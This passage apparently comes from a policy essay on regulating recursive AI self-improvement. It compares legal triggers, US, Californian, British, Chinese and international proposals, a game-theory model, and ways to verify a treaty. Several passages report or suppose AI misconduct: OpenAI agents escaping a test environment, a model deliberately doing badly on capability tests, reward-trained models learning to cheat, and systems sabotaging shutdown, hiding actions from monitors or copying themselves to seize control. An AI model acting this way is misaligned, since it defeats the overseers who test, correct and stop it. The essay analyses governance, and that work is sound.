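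A limit on AI's share of the work also treats every piece of work as equally important. If a university group had agents write 95 percent of the code for a small model that recognises crop diseases, it would exceed the limit even if it checked all the code. At a frontier lab, AI might write only 5 percent of the code for model B, including the test used to decide whether B is safe. If nobody reads that test, the lab has left the most important judgement in the project to AI while staying well under the limit.

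Shares are more useful as information than as limits. A regulator that saw the unreviewed share rise from 5 to 40 percent in six months would know what to investigate, even if neither level was dangerous in itself.

### Who approves the next model

A law could instead forbid any AI system to create or adopt a successor without a person's approval. Field and colleagues quote a version of this rule from a statement that scientists agreed on in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Such a rule needs no benchmark and applies directly to the closed loop.

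Read literally, the rule would also cover a spam filter that retrains itself every night on reported messages. A legislature could fix that by limiting the rule to frontier models. It would be harder to deal with a manager who approves B in five minutes after reading a summary that model A wrote, because the lab would have obeyed the law even though A made every decision that mattered.

The rule also depends on what counts as a new model. If A adjusts B's weights slightly every hour, the lab could count one new model this year, while a regulator could count thousands. Approval may also come only after A has spent months designing B.

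*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that would leave less of this to the lab. A person would have to approve every successor, and an outside review panel would oversee the research and report to a new government body, bypassing the company's board if necessary.

### How fast models improve

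Many people worry about AI research mainly because it could progress too fast for anyone to react. A law could therefore apply to a lab once its models improve at, say, twice their earlier rate.

A definition based on the pace of a lab's progress would cover a struggling lab that catches up by copying competitors' published methods. But it would miss a lab that is running out of ideas and hands all its research to AI just to maintain its old pace. Anthropic's threshold would miss that lab too.

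Speed is also hard to prove. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis. If the law had set the limit at 2, neither a prosecutor nor Anthropic could have proved whether the company had crossed it. An ordinary regulator would probably have done worse than METR, which had worked inside the company.

The measurement also comes late, because it takes several models to establish a trend. A developer that produces a new model every four months needs a year to produce three. At one model a month it needs only three months, but by then each model may have helped build the next.

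### How much computing power a lab uses

Computing power is easier to measure, so existing laws use it to decide which developers they cover. But the amount used to train a model is a poor guide to who or what designed it. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover an enormous weather-forecasting model designed entirely by people, but not B if A had found a way to train it with fewer operations than that.

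A law could instead limit the computing power that goes into the research. On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which would do this. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill's limits as "speed limits".

The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train other models. It would apply to the five labs moving fastest, which Becker did not name. They would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they used for safety and for capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter, according to The San Francisco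 Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

The office could also step in if it found that AI was accelerating fast enough to threaten security or the labs' ability to control their systems, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The bill therefore combines a numerical limit with a trigger that depends on the office's judgement.

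Tadepalli's model, which gives computing power an exponent of 0.45, offers a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow a lab down. If a cap halved the computing power for experiments and nothing else changed, progress would fall to 0.5^0.45, or about 73 percent of its old rate. To halve progress, the state would have to cut experimental computing by about 79 percent. The real effect could be larger, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a cap might reduce labour as well as experiments.

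The cap would also weaken over time. A lab that doubled its number of chips could double its research without exceeding its share. Better methods would also let it do more research under the same cap. If they kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, the office would have to lower the cap by about 23 percent each quarter to keep the research at the same level.

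The law would still have to say which computing counts. If model A runs an experiment to make model B follow instructions more reliably, the result might make B both safer and a better researcher. A lab close to its cap would have an incentive to call the experiment safety work. Even if labs reported honestly, the cap would miss a dangerous discovery that needed very few chips, but restrict a large, closely supervised project to make models use less electricity.

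*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses SB 27 as a bill that could seriously slow progress. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, fearing that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. California legislators also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI on the same day as SB 27, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium doesn't require calculating a cap, but it needs a more precise definition of self-improvement because everything it covers has to stop.

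### What a model can do in tests

A law could also apply to any model that passes a test of AI research ability. It would then apply before the danger arises, because officials would know that the model could do the research before a lab let it.

The disadvantage is that the rule would apply to any model able to do AI research, even one that a hospital uses only to write letters to patients. Once such models are common, the rule would cover thousands of businesses that have no interest in building AI. It might still miss a model that fails the test alone but succeeds when a hundred copies work together with better tools, or one that deliberately does badly on the test.

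Tests are also better at measuring some parts of research than others. Fifteen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones. A program can check in minutes whether A has made some code faster, but finding out whether A's idea for a new training method was good may take months of experiments.

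The interviews show how quickly a fixed test can go out of date. When Field and colleagues asked which milestones would change people's minds, coding ability was the most common answer, with eight mentions. One professor suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A law that had adopted a coding milestone in 2025 would probably cover every frontier lab by now. One frontier lab researcher had said that AI might cross any near-term threshold without it being "that big of a deal".

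No single trigger works well, but a law can use different triggers for different purposes. It can use computing power and revenue to identify the few companies it should cover, and test results showing what their AI systems can do to determine when those companies have to report on their research. It can also require human approval for every new frontier model. None of this requires an official to decide whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Orders to stop work would need further grounds, such as a finding that a particular lab can no longer explain or control a particular system.

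### Six bills in Congress

Federal legislators have proposed nearly the whole range of possibilities, from a few questions for labs to a permanent ban.

| Bill and main sponsors | Trigger | Power | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) | A frontier developer agrees to federal testing before release | Testers can ask how much of the research AI did, and must test the model's own research ability | None | Introduced in August 2026 |
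| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | A serious incident involving a system that cost over $100 million in computing power | Homeland Security can order the company to restrict the system or shut it down | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions | Introduced on July 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and licenses auditors | In the earlier draft, up to $1 million a day for refusing auditors access | Introduced on July 23, 2026 |
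| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Training with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department tests the system, and the developer cannot deploy it without taking part | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | A model recursively improves itself, or changes its own goals, containment or shutdown controls | A ban until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system | Announced in September 2026 |
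| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | AI matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | A permanent ban, plus a pause on advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Unveiled on September 23, 2026 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) avoids most of the difficulty of defining self-improvement because it would require numbers instead of setting a limit. Federal testers could request any figures a lab already keeps on AI's role, an estimate of how much AI work went ahead without human review, and an explanation of how the lab made the estimate. This would give the government its first regular view of several labs' own metrics.

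But the bill covers only labs that choose to sign a testing agreement, and it would forbid the government from signing one without these terms. A lab that didn't want to answer the questions could therefore refuse to sign, and officials would also lose the chance to test its models for weapons or hacking ability. The bill would work much better if it made its terms a legal duty.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security act if a system sabotaged an attempt to shut it down, hid its abilities or actions from its monitors, or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. It could also act if unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

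This bill would do little about a loop that works as intended, because no incident occurs when a lab tells one AI system to build another without supervision and it does so. The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a model that a lab kept to itself would probably fall outside it. And because the bill's computing threshold is set as a price, a lab could use twice as much computing before the law applied if cloud prices halved.

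Representative Ted Lieu cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), but the bill may not cover that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that says so.

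The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold based on computing power but lets officials adjust it by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). This partly answers the complaint about fixed limits, because the Commerce Department could respond to more efficient training without waiting for Congress. The Act's main requirements concern safety frameworks and audits, as in the Great American AI Act draft it came from. Whether it limited automated research would depend largely on what Commerce required the frameworks to contain.

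Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter to congressional leaders, they argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill controls deployment, so its effect on a model that a lab uses only internally would depend on whether "deployment" includes internal use.

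Representative Ro Khanna's proposal is the only one of the six that would ban recursive self-improvement by name. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), a new agency would license both training and deployment, and auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to it. Licensing training would cover models that a lab never releases. What the ban covers would depend on how the final text defines self-improvement. Anthropic would already be violating a broad definition, because Claude writes most of the code behind later versions of Claude, but a lab might be able to avoid a narrowly defined ban with a single human approval.

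*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence by its abilities. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify. Yet a specialised model that excelled at AI research but did poorly at everything else might not qualify, even though it could build the system the bill is meant to prevent. The bill also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but it is hard to imagine a safe way to test for that ability.

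*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a new Cabinet department would enforce the ban. When the sponsors announced their plan, almost three weeks before unveiling the legislation, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that even if the effort failed, it showed that Senator Bernie Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

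The harshest penalties in the table therefore go with some of the loosest definitions, although harsher penalties call for more precise ones. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison would have a good argument that nobody can say which models someone could "easily" modify into a superintelligence. A vague definition does far less harm in the Monitoring Act, where a mistake leads only to an unnecessary question.

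None of the six appears to have become law. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors who want to try again will have to reintroduce their bills, and they could fix the definitions when they do.

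### Pacing

Some of the people building these systems want the government to prepare a limit without imposing one yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, and the Monitoring Act is a direct response to the letter.

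IFP broke the letter into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. It found empirical support for the first. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR estimated that more than 99 percent of the tasks would be automated in 2032. IFP thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative arguments, but it could not rule them out.

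The letter did not explain what pacing would involve, so IFP proposed a conditional version:

1. Experts identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each.
2. If a lab passes a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff away from that research.
3. The lab uses them to spread existing AI more widely, to make automated research safer, or to help society withstand the effects of new models.

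Suppose the threshold concerns AI that designs new training methods without supervision, and A passes it. The lab could keep running A and assign it to drug research, sell more access to it, or have it look for flaws in B's safety tests. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP is trying to prevent jumps as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

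This is a better target than a general ban, because it separates dangerous research from everything else a lab does with AI. IFP also makes a good political argument for preparing early. If a disaster comes first, frightened politicians may choose something much cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

But the plan leaves the hardest part, defining the thresholds, to someone else. The incentives could also partly backfire. A lab that moves its chips from research to serving customers earns more money, which it can use to buy more research chips later. And work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

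Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would be useful even if pacing never happened. IFP wants Congress to require labs to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research, and to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its reported budget. CAISI would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. It would also lead a consortium with industry to develop technology for verifying how developers use AI chips, and to build a data centre where all such use can be checked. IFP also recommends stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease, tighter controls on chips, and technical work with other countries.

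IFP chose these measures partly because they would not systematically disadvantage careful companies or create a regulator that later governments could easily misuse. Funding for CAISI looks most urgent because officials cannot set a sensible threshold for research they do not understand.

### A limit on perplexity

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, have publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development, according to IFP. Any agreement among labs would need a threshold that each lab could measure, and perplexity is one possible metric.

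Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the next three words in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A law or agreement could forbid labs from training a model with a perplexity below some figure on a standard set of texts until they had met the conditions.

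Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and can be tracked while a model is still in training. It does not depend on whether people or AI did the research, so nobody has to define self-improvement.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, it can learn to run experiments or break into computers without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable in this way. This training might also make the model less safe, because a model rewarded for results can learn to cheat.

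A lab could also game the perplexity score, perhaps by adding noise. If it mixed the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a large vocabulary, each correct word would get about half its old probability. The perplexity in the example would rise from 4 to about 8, but the model would still rank the possible words in the same order and be just as useful. An inspector with access to the model's internals could detect this trick, but one who saw only the reported score probably couldn't.

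A perplexity limit might still work as one of several warning signs, especially if inspectors ran the test themselves. But as the main limit on recursive self-improvement, it would barely restrict the process, because model A could do all the research for model B unsupervised, as long as B predicted text no better than the rules allowed.

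## Can one country limit self-improvement alone?

If California or Congress capped automated research, Chinese labs could carry on as before. Opponents of such limits conclude that slowing down merely hands the lead to a rival that may be less careful. Even some people who want AI development to stop accept part of this argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

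### How much delay a leader can afford

The race argument is much weaker against a short delay than against a long one. IFP estimates the American lead at about eight months, or roughly 35 weeks. Suppose a law made every American lab wait two weeks before using a new frontier model for research, as Anthropic now does voluntarily. At three new models a year, the waits would set the labs back by at most six weeks annually, and the lead would last nearly six years if the two countries otherwise advanced equally fast. At one new model a month, the lead would last about a year and a half.

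An American lab's closest rival is usually another American company, so a national law would bind both. Such a law would solve much of the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but not the part that involves China.

IFP wants the United States to lengthen its lead to gain more time and leverage to manage the risks. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and help for companies trying to stop foreign rivals from copying their models' abilities. These measures would make it easier for the United States to delay, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China could reasonably see them as an attempt to keep it behind.

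National rules can be a less confrontational way to prepare for an international agreement. A government has to know what its labs are doing before it can assure another government that they are keeping to a limit, and no American federal law requires labs to report this. A country that already required labs to record how they use their chips could show those records to a foreign inspector.

### When restraint is stable

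The other reply to the race argument is that a runaway system would harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out when this shared harm is enough to stop a race. In his game, two countries (or companies) each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A country that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process does expected damage *r* to both countries.

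The table gives the results for the first country and then the second. In the last column, a second process adds no further damage.

| | *r* = 0.75, damage adds up | *r* = 1.5, damage adds up | *r* = 1.5, damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | −0.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Only the first goes ahead | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| Neither goes ahead | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
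| Is mutual restraint stable? | No | Yes | Yes, but so is racing |

When *r* is 0.75, the first country does better by going ahead whatever the second does. It gets 0.25 instead of 0 if the second holds back, and −0.5 instead of −0.75 if the second goes ahead. The second country faces the same choice, so both go ahead and end up with −0.5, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back won't solve it, because each side gains by breaking that promise. A penalty worth more than 0.25 for going ahead alone would make mutual restraint stable.

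When *r* is 1.5 and the damage adds up, going ahead does a country more harm than good whatever its rival does, so it should hold back even if its rival doesn't. More generally, when the damage adds up, both countries gain from a race if *r* is below 0.5, face the dilemma if it is between 0.5 and 1, and should each hold back whatever the other does if it is above 1.

The last column applies when the danger is either real for everyone or not real at all. If any self-improvement process would end humanity, a second one makes nothing worse. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one is lighting them anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks this is close to the argument people actually give for racing. He also finds it an odd position to end up in, and suggests people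 could reach it only by habit, having always lit small candles before the large ones arrived.

In this case each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if a country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back too. The general threshold is 1/*r*, so if *r* were 10, the country would need to be only just over 10 percent sure. Verification is therefore valuable even when neither side wants to cheat, and the greater the danger, the less reliable verification has to be.

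The model leaves out much of what worries governments. Conitzer assumes that a rival's success affects a country only through the shared damage, and notes that giving it another value would not change his argument. That is true if the value is the same whatever the country itself does. But a country might suffer an extra loss only when it holds back and its rival goes ahead, because it falls behind militarily. If that loss were more than 0.5, racing would also be stable in the middle column.

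No one knows *r*, either. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI to list the conditions under which self-improvement should proceed. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fewer software vulnerabilities to assurance that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so widely because the members were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, some imagined AI that runs factories and robots, and others imagined AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Governments could disagree in the same way, and a government that believes *r* is 0.25 will go ahead whatever its rival does.

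### What Britain requires

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, which has no AI statute. General laws, such as data protection law, apply to labs there, and the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models only when their developers agree. The institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

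On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He wants nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

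The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on a general principle of human control because the United States and China are both members. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and such a principle has the same weakness as a rule requiring human approval, which a manager can satisfy in five minutes. Britain could regulate DeepMind's London research without waiting for other countries to agree. EconoTimes reports that the British government also plans new cybersecurity reviews and legislation.

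### What China requires

China's main binding rules on AI concern services for the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. The Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab that used model A only to build model B would therefore fall outside them, much as an American lab might fall outside the EU's AI Act on the narrow reading. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no limit on automated research.

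No Chinese rule in force appears to name recursive self-improvement, but China's official AI Safety Governance Framework covers related risks. The 2024 version warned that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people, and the 2025 version added the prevention of loss of control to its principles. The framework is guidance, however, and an AI that copies itself is different from one that designs a better successor.

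Chinese commentators have discussed it in much more detail. In July 2026, Huxiu carried an essay from a column of the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper, whose author proposed five levels of regulation:

| Level | What AI does | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatically optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
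| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Restrict its resources and permissions; accept outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Get a special licence and undergo continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

One critic proposes breaking up the self-improvement loop, objecting that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals start from what a model can do. Four "gates" would limit the AI's freedom to modify itself, control its access to key resources, stop one system from handling every step, and require human approval for major changes.

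This is one author's proposal, and there is no sign that the Chinese government has adopted it. It handles the closed loop better than a threshold on training compute because it regulates how a lab arranges the work. But the boundary between levels 3 and 4 would be hard to apply. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research in August 2026, which suggests level 3. A regulator that looked at who wrote the code could have put the company at level 4, where it would need a licence.

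### What the international statements ask for

Scientists from China and the West reached a common position well before their governments did. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The rule is not binding, but it shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a limit.

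In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to have their models tested before deployment and independently evaluated, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The text does not mention self-improvement or create any legal duty, and the United States, China and Britain were not among its first signatories.

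Campaigners thought the leaders should have gone further. Three days after the call, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, urged every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He also wanted governments to license AI systems before development and release, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and shut unsafe companies out of domestic markets. The last measure gives countries with no frontier labs an answer to the race argument, since losing customers could be the kind of penalty that makes restraint stable in Conitzer's dilemma.

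A few days later, the institute's policy director replied to the leaders' call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He asked countries to press companies to limit self-improvement until research has made it safe, as the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Brakel also wanted more money for verification hardware that could support a deal between the United States and China.

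AI Safety Connect and its partners, CeSIA and The Future Society, made a more specific request in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They asked governments to turn the companies' own limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority with legal powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use only internally, and negotiations on international thresholds would begin immediately. The companies' limits are a practical starting point, but they differ widely, so governments would have to choose between them.

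None of these groups can bind a state or a lab. But on November 9, nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) alongside nine governments. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That would cover a model that is building another model. The declaration contains no penalties and does not say when a developer must shut a model down. Britain, France and Japan signed it, but the United States, China and Google did not.

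American opposition is the most obvious obstacle to anything stronger. Aguirre notes that in September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. At a UN Security Council meeting that week, Britain backed global standards while the United States opposed new governance structures (Pandey, 2026, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*). Amodei, unlike his government, proposed international systems for evaluating models and verifying agreements, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

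### How anyone would check

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and a building that draws a lot of electricity. Inspectors can track the chips from the factory and watch for unexplained power use.

Scher and colleagues build their treaty on this. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and below the amount used for some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1. Verification would have three parts:

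1. Governments find existing AI chips through sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, and track every new one.
2. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site.
3. Inspectors at these sites check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They rely on physical access until tamper-resistant monitoring can be built into the chips.

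If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about a week to perform 10^22. The limit on chips is therefore much better at preventing secret runs above the ban's threshold than smaller ones.

Smaller runs matter because research keeps making them more productive. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations could do in a little over four years what a run of 10^24 does today. If AI doubled the rate, reaching that point would take about two years. A single idea can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

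The draft would therefore restrict research as well, but compliance is much harder to verify. A new training method may exist only as a few pages of code, or in someone's head, and a researcher can try it on a handful of chips. Because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

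Automated research undermines this plan. If copies of an AI model do the research, a government can't find the researchers by counting people, and the chips that run them may look just like chips that answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, because controls would otherwise have to cover the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. Labs' models now do a large share of that research, so a treaty signed today would probably need at least some controls on use.

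### Objections to a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that their treaty would give up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these costs. A government that thinks the risk is far lower would have no reason to accept them. The treaty might also have to last for decades.

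Some critics fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Defenders of the treaty reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That assumes the superintelligence would obey its makers, whereas the surveillance would begin immediately. The reply therefore supports strict limits on inspectors' powers as well as the treaty itself.

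Enforcement is another weak point. The draft leaves existing chips intact, so a country that quit the treaty could resume quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories would give others perhaps a decade to respond, but it would cost much more. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a state that kept building, and could then use other means to disrupt the project. If those included sabotage or force, a mistaken accusation could start a conflict.

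A treaty milder than a ban would be easier to sign but could be harder to verify. Under a ban, any large training run is a violation, so inspectors don't need to know its purpose. If countries agreed to use at most a fifth of their computing power for self-improvement, inspectors would have to work out what each experiment was for. They would need to see far more of a lab's secrets to do that.

Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their treaty, and propose working toward it in stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. IFP recommends a more modest version of the first stage, in which the United States would use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without foreign cooperation,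 which would give the United States some evidence about China's labs even if the talks failed.
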